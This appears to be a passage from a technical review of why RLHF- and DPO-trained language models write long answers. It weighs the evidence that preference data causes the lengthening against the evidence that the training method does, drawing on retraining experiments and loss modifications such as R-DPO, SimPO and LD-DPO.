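The release of Llama 4 in April 2025 allows something close to a comparison between two versions of one commercial model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer and blogger Willison reported the ranking, then added a correction that the score of 1417 belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta had released.

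In a statement that Willison (2025) reprinted, the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They also published more than 2,000 of its battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the entry's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The operators then tested the version that Meta had released, and AiNews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

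Length alone probably doesn't explain how Meta's experimental version of Maverick reached second place. Some of its success came from presentation, since it dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone. But at a coefficient of 0.238, an extra standard deviation of length adds about 41 points on Arena's rating scale, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Emojis had almost no effect on votes once the regression included the other features. The released Maverick was wordier on YapBench than both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it ranked below them on Chatbot Arena.

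The incident shows that a developer can tune a chat model towards what voters like and end up with longer answers. Which part of the tuning lengthened them is unknown. Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality", which could mean new preference pairs, a different reward model, different example answers or some combination. Outsiders can't check which of Meta's changes involved preference data.

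The same problem applies to most of the models on YapBench. The YapIndex of the Chinese GLM series fell from 1,427 for version 4.5 to 931 for 4.6 and 66 for 4.7. All three versions joined Arena's text leaderboard between August and December 2025. GLM's developer, Z.ai, could have caused such a drop by rebalancing its preference pairs, adding a length penalty or rewriting its example answers.

The Olmo models are an exception to the secrecy because the Allen Institute for AI publishes their training data. Olmo 2 32B scores 269 on YapBench, and the reasoning model Olmo 3.1 32B Think scores 531. These scores can't show what caused the difference, because the developers changed the underlying model, the example answers and the preference pairs between the two releases. But because the data is public, other researchers can retrain the model with only the preference pairs changed.

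## Retraining on balanced, filtered or rewritten pairs

If preference pairs cause a model's long answers, training the same model on different pairs should change the length of its answers. Researchers have tested this by dropping pairs until length no longer predicted the label, adding pairs whose labels length can't explain, rewriting responses, and choosing which models write them. These tests come closest to the definition of attribution given at the start, but changing the lengths in a dataset usually changes other things too.

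### Length balancing

Suppose a dataset has 300 pairs in which the chosen response is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 200 in which it is 20 tokens shorter. Always picking the longer response would be right 60% of the time. Dropping 100 of the 300 leaves 200 of each kind, so picking the longer response is then right half the time. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data this way within each ten-token range of length difference, then retrained their reward models on what remained. The table shows each result before and after balancing.

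| Dataset | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Length of policy's answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 | 230 → not reported |
| Stack | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 | 257 → 148 |
| RLCD | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 | 94 → 82 |

The Stack results give the clearest support for blaming the data. The SFT model's answers averaged 203 tokens. Ordinary RLHF raised that average to 257, while RLHF with the balanced reward model lowered it to 148. Both runs used the same starting model and algorithm, so on this dataset RLHF lengthened answers only when the preference pairs favoured longer ones. Balancing also removed at least 19% of the pairs, but that reduction is unlikely to explain the 109-token difference.

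The simulated annotators preferred the balanced policy's answers to the ordinary RLHF policy's 57% of the time. Some of that advantage may be an artefact of the balanced policy's shorter answers being finished. Nearly all of the ordinary policy's answers must have reached the 256-token limit, and some of the examples printed in the paper break off mid-sentence.

The answers oddly became much shorter than the SFT model's even though the reward hardly correlated with length. A possible reason is that balanced data teaches the reward model to penalize length itself. Suppose the longer response in a typical pair has 20 extra tokens and one extra useful fact, and that the fact alone adds 0.4 to its log-odds of winning. In balanced data the longer response still wins only half the time, so a reward model that gives credit for the fact has to subtract 0.4 for the 20 tokens, or 0.02 each. Reward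 and length are then uncorrelated overall, but the policy can raise its reward by cutting words that carry no facts. *One Bias After Another* suspected a similar overcorrection in newer reward models.

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model's accuracy was 52.6%, only two standard errors above chance with about 1,600 test pairs, and Singhal and colleagues report no policy trained on it. However, when Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* with Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, balancing lowered accuracy only from 62.2% to 59.1%. WebGPT's labels evidently contain something besides length that a better starting model can learn.

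Bu and colleagues also trained a policy with balancing. Their SFT model averaged 198 tokens per answer, the ordinary RLHF policy 261, and the balanced policy 125. As on Stack, balancing left answers well below their starting length. This time the shortening seems to have reduced quality, because GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 45%, with the rest tied.

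Balancing had much less effect on RLCD. The correlation stayed at 0.62, and the policy's answers grew by 23 tokens instead of 35, about a third less. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models can rely on easy features such as length even when the data is balanced. Another possibility is that the reward model learned to tell helpful responses from unhelpful ones, the contrast used to create RLCD's pairs, and that the policy's more helpful answers tend to be longer. The pairs would then still cause the lengthening, but through their content rather than how often the longer response won, and longer-is-better accuracy can't detect that kind of influence.

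To test their idea that a few easy pairs create the bias, Singhal and colleagues trained only on pairs for which the reward model's confidence had stayed low, roughly half of the data. The correlation with length fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only to 0.67 on WebGPT and 0.57 on RLCD, and all three policies still wrote longer answers than the SFT model. Easy pairs are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It would also help to know how long the responses in the remaining pairs were, because selecting pairs for other reasons can change how often the longer response wins. When Driss and colleagues used influence functions to keep a tenth of their Arena pairs, the shorter response won in 57.2% of them, against 39.9% in a random tenth.

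*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) split UltraFeedback by whether the chosen response was longer or shorter than the rejected one, and ran DPO on each part. Training on the longer-chosen pairs went much like training on the full set, but training on the shorter-chosen pairs collapsed. Apparently, then, reversing the length preference in the data doesn't simply make DPO produce short answers instead of long ones. The paper attributes the collapse to the way DPO calculates its implicit reward, so the result is partly about the method.

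The model being trained also affects how strongly it learns a length bias from the data. Bu and colleagues trained three reward models on the same WebGPT pairs, with and without balancing, and measured the rank correlation between reward and length.

| Starting model | Ordinary pairs | Balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.27 | −0.04 |

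Balancing the pairs removed most of the correlation in every case, which is good evidence that the correlation came from them. But the same pairs produced nearly twice the correlation in one model as in another. Bu and colleagues also report that some combinations of model and dataset showed no exploitation of length in their preliminary experiments.

### Adding pairs that length can't explain

Singhal and colleagues also tried adding new pairs while keeping all the original ones. Their method, random pairing, labels a prompt's own rejected response as better than a chosen response from another prompt. If the prompt were about Jupiter, a mediocre answer about Jupiter would beat an excellent answer about baking bread. To rank such pairs correctly, a reward model has to account for whether the response fits the prompt.

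They added 25% more data in this way. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.37 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.43 on RLCD. Unlike balancing, this cost no accuracy. On Stack, accuracy even rose from 70% to 72.6%. (Rejected responses tend to be the shorter ones, so the added pairs probably also favour brevity a little, although the method isn't aimed at length.)

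The effect on the policies was much less regular:

| Dataset | SFT model | Ordinary RLHF | With random pairing | Win rate against ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 tokens | 230 tokens | 139 tokens | 49% |
| Stack | 203 tokens | 257 tokens | 256 tokens | 58% |
| RLCD | 59 tokens | 94 tokens | 112 tokens | 44% |

On WebGPT, 70% of the lengthening disappeared and the judges' preferences barely changed. On RLCD, the reward model correlated less with length than before, but the policy's answers became longer. The correlation is measured on samples from the SFT model, and during training the policy can start producing answers unlike any of those samples. On Stack, random pairing raised the win rate about as much as balancing did without shortening the answers, so the improvement there didn't depend on shorter answers.

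Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, developed the same idea on a much larger scale at Google DeepMind. They started from 700,000 pairs drawn from eight sources, in about 60% of which the chosen response was longer. They shuffled responses between prompts and labelled the new pairs by two rules:

- A response written for the prompt beats one written for another prompt.
- Two responses written for other prompts tie.

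Because most of these pairs would be too easy, they kept only those on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The final set had 2.4 million pairs, and its chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. The filter probably contributed to this difference, because an ordinary reward model that favors length will make its worst mistakes on long, irrelevant responses, and the filter keeps those pairs.

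Liu and colleagues used the ordinary reward model and the new one to label fresh answers from Gemma-2-9B, Google's open model, and trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels. The new labels shortened the average answer from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. They also raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the uncontrolled one from 41.1% to 43.3%. Even without training a policy, using the ordinary model to select the best of eight Gemma answers gave an average length of 3,072 characters, compared with 1,770 for the new model.

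The paper claims to prove that the added pairs remove any effect of cues that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, but this claim is too strong. A reward model could follow the rule "prefer the response that fits the prompt, and if both fit, prefer the longer one". This rule gets every added pair right and still benefits from the 60% tilt toward longer responses in the original pairs. In practice the reward model seems not to have learned this rule, perhaps because a general preference for length would have caused errors on so many of the added pairs. The experiments did produce shorter answers, but the proof doesn't guarantee the same result on other data.

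The new reward model was also trained on more than three times as much data as the old one, so some of its improvement may come from the extra data rather than the removal of cues. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but its accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant cues matter less in mathematics and coding, which would explain why accuracy on reasoning didn't improve but not why it fell.

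A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence about cause, because the researchers planted the cue themselves. They put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of a random tenth of the chosen responses and retrained both reward models. They then added the phrase to some of Gemma's answers, regardless of quality, and used each reward model to select the best answer. The ordinary reward model favoured answers with the phrase more than the new one did. A reward model can therefore learn to favour a meaningless feature from the labels even when 90% of the chosen responses lack it.

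### Rewriting the responses

Dropping or adding pairs doesn't change the responses, so length and content stay mixed together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate the two with counterfactual pairs. They took 50,000 pairs from the collection Liu and colleagues used, all with a clearly longer preferred response, and had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 variants. Half of the variants kept a response's meaning and changed its length, for example by adding filler or pruning repetition. The other half kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting wrong ones.

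Kim and colleagues first used the variants to find suspicious pairs. Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a short response B. If it switches to B when A is shortened to B's length without changing A's meaning, its original preference probably rested on length. The researchers flagged a pair when more than half of its variants caused such a switch, which happened for 47% of the pairs. For each flagged pair, they added training examples in which B beats the shortened A, and others in which A beats a version of itself with the same length but worse content. This produced 412,286 new pairs.

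Kim and colleagues discarded the original labels and used scores from a reference reward model, based on the three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA, rather than human judgments. When that model scores B above the shortened A, the method treats B as better. The 47% therefore measures how easily the reference model's ranking reverses, not how many human choices depend on length. An inaccurate reward model will often reverse its ranking for no good reason.

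The retrained reward models weren't good at identifying the better response. The two that Kim and colleagues retrained in full scored 49% and 51% on RewardBench, where guessing would give about 50%. When Arena voters preferred a much shorter response, the baseline model agreed with them 25% of the time and the retrained models 49 to 51% of the time. A model that had stopped using length and had learned few other signs of quality would get about the same result.

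The policies are more impressive. The table compares their answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval. Lengths are probably in characters. ODIN, a rival method, splits the reward into one part for length and one for quality.

| Policy | Length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 2,061 | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 2,048 | 28.5% | 19.0% |
| ODIN | 1,026 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
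| RLHF with rewritten pairs | 1,118 | 32.6% | 37.2% |

Retraining on the rewritten pairs nearly halved answer length and raised the win rate even without length control. Shorter answers alone can't explain the higher win rate, because ODIN's answers were about as short and did far worse. Such a gain is hard to explain when the reward models scored near chance on RewardBench, unless they are much better at comparing this policy's answers than RewardBench's.

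The first two rows matter most for explaining where long answers come from. Ordinary RLHF didn't lengthen the answers, although its reward model gave clearly higher scores to longer responses. The SFT model was already writing answers of more than 2,000 characters. The experiment shows that changing the pairs can shorten a model's answers, but it can't trace lengthening to the original pairs because none occurred. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining on rewritten pairs can't do so either, because they retrained only the reward model and not the model that writes the answers.

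### Pairs from a large and a small model

The 2023 experiments used models that are now very old. The Allen Institute for AI ran a more recent test, changing the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without a long reasoning phase. Many of the pairs followed the method of *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, with the chosen response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT judge labeled others. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the first group, and at least 538 tokens longer in a fifth of the judged pairs.

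The developers filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. They applied the limit only to those pairs because they consider extra length useful for reasoning tasks. Such a limit is weaker than balancing, since a dataset in which every chosen response was 90 tokens longer than the rejected one would pass unchanged.

The developers trained models with several cutoffs and compared the best model from each to choose the limit. The report describes the outcome only in words, without lengths or scores for each cutoff. Filtering "substantially" reduced the average length of the model's answers after DPO. It also lowered scores on length-sensitive tests, particularly the mathematics benchmarks AIME and MATH. In the developers' informal trials, people almost always preferred the model with shorter answers, and the developers accepted the lower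 scores.

The loss was temporary. The length-filtered model started with lower scores than the unfiltered one, but it improved more steadily and finished ahead during the reinforcement learning that follows DPO in Olmo 3's training. For the 7B model, the developers guess that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per response. *Olmo 3* is some of the best evidence that length in the pairs affects a modern model trained with DPO, but without figures it can't show how much of the lengthening came from the pairs.

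Olmo 3's developers say that larger models write longer responses, while *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* found the opposite in its own pairs. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that whether the larger model writes more depends on which models are compared. They started with Olmo 2 1B's preference data, in which many models had answered the prompts and a judge had ranked the answers. They then had different pairs of models answer the same prompts.

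| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Chosen is longer | Median difference (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | Many models | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 723 |
| Olmo-2-7B | Olmo-2-1B | 48% | 0 |
| Olmo-2-32B | Olmo-2-1B | 44% | −8 |

No rater judged the pairs in the last four rows, so the 81% and 87% come entirely from how the pairs were built. Both are well above all the earlier figures for human votes.

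Curci and colleagues work out how strong such a cue becomes. Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as running to more than 300 words. If the large model's responses have it with probability p and the small model's with probability q, and the two write independently, then guessing the label from that feature alone is right with probability

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

Suppose a large model writes the chosen response in every pair and a small model writes the rejected one. If 80% of the large model's responses and 30% of the small model's are over 300 words, guessing that a response was chosen whenever it is over 300 words, and rejected otherwise, is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make length a weaker cue. Using many models does, because a wordy model will sometimes supply the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, but the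 cue will remain if better models generally write longer answers.

The retraining results suggest that length is only one such cue. DPO on the original data raised Olmo 2 1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while DPO on data from single pairs of models lowered it by a mean of 0.1 points. The Olmo pairs also did poorly, although they have almost no length tilt. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, distinguished chosen from rejected responses with a ROC-AUC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. Limiting length differences would leave these cues in place. Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models without using a judge, and the average score improved for three of the four models they trained.

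The results cover benchmark scores, not the length of the trained models' answers. The training also used a version of DPO that divides by response length, which should weaken the effect of any length imbalance between preferred and rejected answers.

### Prompts that call for long answers

Bu and colleagues object that balancing treats length as irrelevant for every prompt. They contrast requests to "explain to me like I'm five", where they think people want a full answer, with specific questions such as what makes garlic spicy. They argue that a reward model trained on balanced pairs does badly on the first kind of prompt because it has unlearned a real human preference.

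They tested this by dividing WebGPT's pairs into two groups, which they call length-sensitive and length-neutral. A pair is length-neutral if the chosen response was the shorter one, and every other pair is length-sensitive. These names are misleading, because a pair counts as length-sensitive even if the rater picked the long answer only because the short one was wrong. The table gives each reward model's accuracy in each group and the unweighted average of the two.

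| Reward model | Shorter response not chosen | Shorter response chosen | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% |
| Balanced | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| Prompt-dependent | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Balancing the training pairs lowers accuracy on the full test set from 62.2% to 59.1%, which Bu and colleagues treat as damage. But it raises accuracy by a percentage point when pairs won by the longer response and pairs won by the shorter one are weighted equally. The ordinary model's advantage therefore exists only because the test set, like the training set, contains more pairs in which the longer response won. Whether losing that advantage matters depends on whether the raters who chose the longer response had good reason to, which is disputed.

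The policy results support the objection better. On prompts from the length-sensitive group, GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy's answer 20% of the time and the ordinary policy's 56% of the time. On the other prompts, the figures were 30% and 34%. Both policies had written new answers, and the grouping gave GPT-4o no indication of which length to prefer. A longer response therefore seems more likely to win on prompts where a longer response won before. If GPT-4o generally prefers longer answers, that could explain some of the balanced policy's losses, but it would less easily explain the difference between the groups.

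Their remedy is a reward model with three outputs: a quality score, a length score, and a weight that depends only on the prompt. The total is

reward = quality + weight(prompt) × length score

Training pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length score to be highly correlated with it. The weight on the length score can then be large for an open-ended request and small for a specific question. To check the weights, Bu and colleagues looked at four Reddit forums, including ones for baking and legal advice. People's ratings rose with length more strongly on some forums than on others, and the new model's reliance on length matched these differences more closely than an ordinary reward model's did.

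The policy trained with this reward model wrote 228 tokens per answer, compared with 198 for the SFT model and 261 for ordinary RLHF. GPT-4o preferred its answers 37% of the time and the ordinary RLHF policy's 28% of the time, and it came out ahead on both groups of prompts. At least some of the added length on WebGPT was therefore probably welcome, and balancing the pairs removed it along with the rest. Bu and colleagues removed about half of the added length without dropping or relabelling any of WebGPT's pairs, by changing what the reward model could do with the same data.

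## Changing the training method while keeping the data

Bu and colleagues halved the added length on WebGPT without changing any of the preference pairs. Results like this support the main alternative to the data explanation, which is that preference pairs have only a slight bias towards length and the training method amplifies it.

The best-known evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic HH and Reddit TL;DR, where chosen responses are 5% and 8% longer than rejected ones. They used three values of β (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05) and sampled 256 answers from each model. The answers were about twice as long as those in the data, well outside the range of lengths usually found there, and they grew longer as β fell.

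A 5% gap that turns into a doubling looks like a sign that something other than the labels is at work. However, the RLHF objective itself predicts an increase of about this size. Suppose that raters lean slightly towards longer responses and that lengths follow a normal distribution with variance s², both in the data and in the SFT model's answers. If chosen responses are g tokens longer on average, the reward per token that fits the labels is about g/s². The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), which moves the average length by s² times the reward per token, divided by β:

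extra length ≈ s² · (g / s²) / β = g / β

The length gap in HH is 3.9 tokens, so the predicted increase is 8 tokens at β = 0.5, 39 at 0.1 and 78 at 0.05, which would double the average length. In TL;DR, the gap is 2.7 tokens and summaries are about 37 tokens long, and the predicted increases are 5, 27 and 54. These predictions match Park and colleagues' results only roughly, because real lengths aren't normally distributed and training may not reach the exact solution. Still, an increase much larger than the gap in the data isn't evidence against the data being its source.

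RLHF with a separate reward model also amplifies errors, and these can make answers shorter as well as longer. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that summarisation models became too verbose when trained for general quality and too brief when trained for factual accuracy. Both were trained with PPO, but on different documents and with different reward models. PPO seems to amplify whatever preference the reward contains, which fits Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness experiment, where PPO didn't lengthen answers because the reward didn't favour long ones.

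Eisenstein and colleagues also show that the labels only loosely determine that preference. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, changing only the random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning. The mid-sized models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out TL;DR pairs (mean 69.3%, standard deviation 0.7 points). Yet two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different outputs first among 16 more than half the time. Combining five reward models reduced the errors that differed between them but not the errors they shared, which included excess verbosity. An error that persists across seeds probably comes from something all the models have in common, such as the labels or the type of text used in pretraining.

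### Charging DPO for length

Park and colleagues' remedy starts from the RLHF objective and subtracts a charge α for every token, with |y| standing for the number of tokens in a response:

maximise: average [ r(x, y) − α|y| ] − β · KL( policy ‖ SFT model )

The rest follows the derivation of DPO. The best policy now multiplies the SFT model's probability by exp((r − α|y|)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + α|y|, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within each pair. The resulting loss, usually called R-DPO, is

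−log sigmoid( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] + α(|chosen| − |rejected|) )

The new term attributes part of each choice to length, which leaves less for the policy to learn from that choice. A pair's weight in a training step is proportional to sigmoid(−z), where z is everything inside the sigmoid in the loss. At the start of training, the policy equals the SFT model, so z is just the length term. With α at 0.01 and a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, z is 1 and the weight falls from 0.50 without the term to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

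With the length penalty's weight α set to 0.01 for HH and 0.05 for TL;DR, answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. When GPT-4 compared answers with the chosen responses in the data, the penalty made no significant difference to the win rate, which rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR. Park and colleagues' larger gains, close to 20% on HH and 15% on TL;DR, come from comparing models with answers of equal length. These comparisons were between models with a small β and a length penalty and models with a β of 0.5 and no penalty, so the penalized models had also moved further from the SFT model. The gains show that models could learn more than length from the preference pairs, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

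DPO also learned length first. On HH with β at 0.1, ordinary DPO nearly doubled answer length within the first tenth of a pass through the data and reached its best win rate there. The rest of the two passes increased length and divergence from the SFT model without raising the win rate. A run with a length penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the divergence.

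The preference data alone doesn't easily explain why answers stayed long despite the length penalty. Under the assumptions behind g/β, the labels in HH reward each token by about 0.0007. A penalty of 0.01 per token is 14 times as large, so the exact solution would produce answers much shorter than the SFT model's, but Park and colleagues' model still produced slightly longer ones. Either training stopped far from the exact solution, or DPO adds length in a way that the labels don't explain.

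Park and colleagues found that DPO's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but that length explained 30 to 46% of the reward's variance on the trained policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits errors outside its training data, much as RLHF exploits a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues call this a structural weakness of DPO-like objectives, and note that length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in 11 of the 12 settings with a length penalty.

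Some of this correlation is automatic, though. The implicit reward adds up β log(π/π₀) over the tokens of an answer. On text that the policy wrote itself, these terms are positive on average, because the policy more often picks tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the SFT model does. A longer answer has more terms, so its total tends to be higher. A policy trained on pairs that had nothing to do with length would probably show the same pattern, so the 30 to 46% should be compared with the figure for such a policy before it is treated as evidence of length exploitation.

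### Does DPO favour length whatever the labels?

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* argues that DPO itself favours length because it computes rewards by summing over tokens. On this account, a chosen response that is much longer than the rejected one contributes more terms to the sum, so DPO overestimates its reward and lets the pair influence training more. When the chosen response is shorter, DPO underestimates its reward and the pair has less influence.

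The two parts of this argument work against each other. In DPO, a larger reward gap reduces the weight on a pair, while the gradient of a response's log-probability grows with length because it sums over every token. But DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses in the same way that it raises the probability of chosen ones. If long responses were chosen and rejected equally often, the effects on length would largely cancel, at least early in training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) includes this missing condition, stating that DPO's gradient encourages verbosity if chosen responses are systematically longer.

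Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) make a different argument in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that the loss is π(rejected)/π(chosen) times as sensitive to the chosen response's probability as to the rejected one's. A response's probability shrinks with every token. If each token had a probability of one half, a 300-token response would be 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than a 200-token one. They infer that DPO strongly promotes the chosen response when it is the longer one. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly suppresses it, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter one more likely.

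The enormous factor disappears in practice because training adjusts the model's parameters, and a parameter's effect on a response's probability is proportional to that probability. The two factors cancel, so DPO weights the logarithms of the two probabilities equally. The last step of the argument is more plausible, since a model can learn to avoid one long answer without learning to write short ones.

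Whatever the theory is worth, it has led to three methods that change how the loss counts tokens:

- *SimPO* (2024) drops the SFT model from the loss and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) sets it out, the reward is (β/|y|) log π(y), and the chosen response must also beat the rejected one by a fixed margin γ.
- SamPO, the method from the down-sampling paper, keeps the SFT model but picks tokens at random from the longer response until both sides have equally many.
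- LD-DPO, from Liu, Bai and colleagues, counts tokens fully up to the length of the shorter response and gives the rest a weight α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, a 300-token response paired with a 200-token one counts as 250 tokens.

Liu, Bai and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback with each method. The "base" models had only just been trained to follow instructions, and the "chat" models were the developers' finished versions. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer on AlpacaEval.

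| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 246 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama-2-13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 471 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Qwen2-7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 181 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 365 | 430 | 399 | 356 |

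Every alternative produced shorter answers than DPO from the same pairs, so the method matters. But SimPO and SamPO, which most directly remove the advantage of more tokens, still left answers longer than before training in all six cases. SimPO removed between 11% and 74% of the lengthening, and SamPO between 9% and 59%. If summing over tokens were the whole cause, both should have removed nearly all of it. Labels that favour longer responses could explain the remainder.

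LD-DPO had the shortest answers in five of the six cases and the highest length-controlled win rate in all six. It did worse when α was zero, which makes the loss ignore the extra tokens in the longer response. Liu, Bai and colleagues take this to mean that longer responses contain things people want, which the model can't learn if the loss ignores the extra text.

The SamPO paper's results are less consistent. On Tülu 2 13B, DPO lengthened answers from 262 to 372 tokens. Answers were 339 tokens long with SamPO and 283 with a version that averaged over tokens instead of sampling them. With Pythia 2.8B on HH, answers were 113 tokens long with SamPO and 250 with DPO, but on TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, at 70 tokens against 54. SimPO's answers on HH averaged 15 tokens. One was just "Sure!", while the preferred response in the data offered to provide some links.

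Results for DPO also vary between studies. In the SamPO paper, training the chat version of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback left answer length almost unchanged, at 421 tokens before and 422 after. Liu, Bai and colleagues used the same model and dataset and found an increase of 21%. The studies evidently generated answers differently, since the model's answer lengths before DPO don't match, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to read much into any single measurement of DPO's effect.

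The strongest evidence that the summed loss mishandles length comes from pairs whose chosen response is shorter. Ordinary DPO on 27,000 such pairs from UltraFeedback produced the collapse described earlier, in which the model averaged 40.6 over five benchmarks, compared with 51.0 after training on pairs whose chosen response was longer. Training with SamPO on the same two sets gave 49.7 and 50.8. Changing only the loss nearly closed the gap, so the shorter chosen responses can't have caused the collapse.

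### Newer tests of the two explanations

*BA-DPO* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using 30,847 judgments by the 227 annotators of MultiPref. When one response has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, its loss adds a term θ to the comparison if the longer response was chosen and subtracts θ if it was rejected. This resembles R-DPO, except that training estimates θ from the annotators' choices, whereas the developer sets R-DPO's length penalty. The loss still sums over tokens as DPO does.

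Using θ to account for the annotators' general preference for longer responses removed about half of DPO's lengthening in models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, with no drop in judged quality. The other half could come from length differences too small to meet the 1.5 threshold, from content that happens to be longer, or from the training loss. *BA-DPO* also reports that methods that target only length, such as R-DPO and SamPO, leave other biases in place or replace one shortcut with another.

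In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, changing only the labels also changed the length of the policy's answers. The idea that DPO amplifies a length bias in the labels is therefore better supported than the idea that it lengthens answers regardless of what the labels favour.

A fix to the loss may also do little when training keeps producing new preference pairs. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a model trained with repeated rounds of DPO had an average answer length of 1,709. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced the average to 1,689, and R-DPO reduced it to 1,613, which is less than 6% below 1,709. The paper argues for keeping biased preferences out of each round instead.

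Some developers nonetheless treat the loss function as a known problem. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that improves itself by generating its own preference pairs. They replace DPO's sum over tokens with a per-token average because, they say, longer chosen responses otherwise contribute too much to the gradient.

Comparisons between methods also depend on tuning. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tried nine combinations of learning rate and β on two preference datasets. For Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination that gave the best overall benchmark scores with one dataset gave the worst with the other. Liu, Bai and colleagues set β to 0.1 for DPO, R-DPO and SamPO, which may have suited some methods better than others.

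### Correcting the reward model

In RLHF, developers can correct for length in the reward model without changing how they train the policy. *ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs that share a network and together predict the raters' choices. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to. The developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the remaining score had almost no correlation with length, predicted preferences nearly as well as before and led to better policies at equal answer lengths.

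Discarding the length output can remove useful information along with the bias. If longer answers win because they contain more useful facts, the length output can end up with the credit for those facts too. This may partly explain why ODIN's short answers did so badly in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct rewards without retraining. They treat each reward as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus at each length by fitting a smooth curve to the rewards of responses of similar length, then subtract it. Suppose a 1,000-character answer scores 1.0 and a 2,000-character answer scores 1.4. If typical scores at those lengths are 0.5 and 1.2, the corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.2, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

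Correcting reward scores for length raised results on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. Subtracting a fixed 0.001 per character instead gave an average gain of 2.18. The models with the strongest bias towards length improved the most. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

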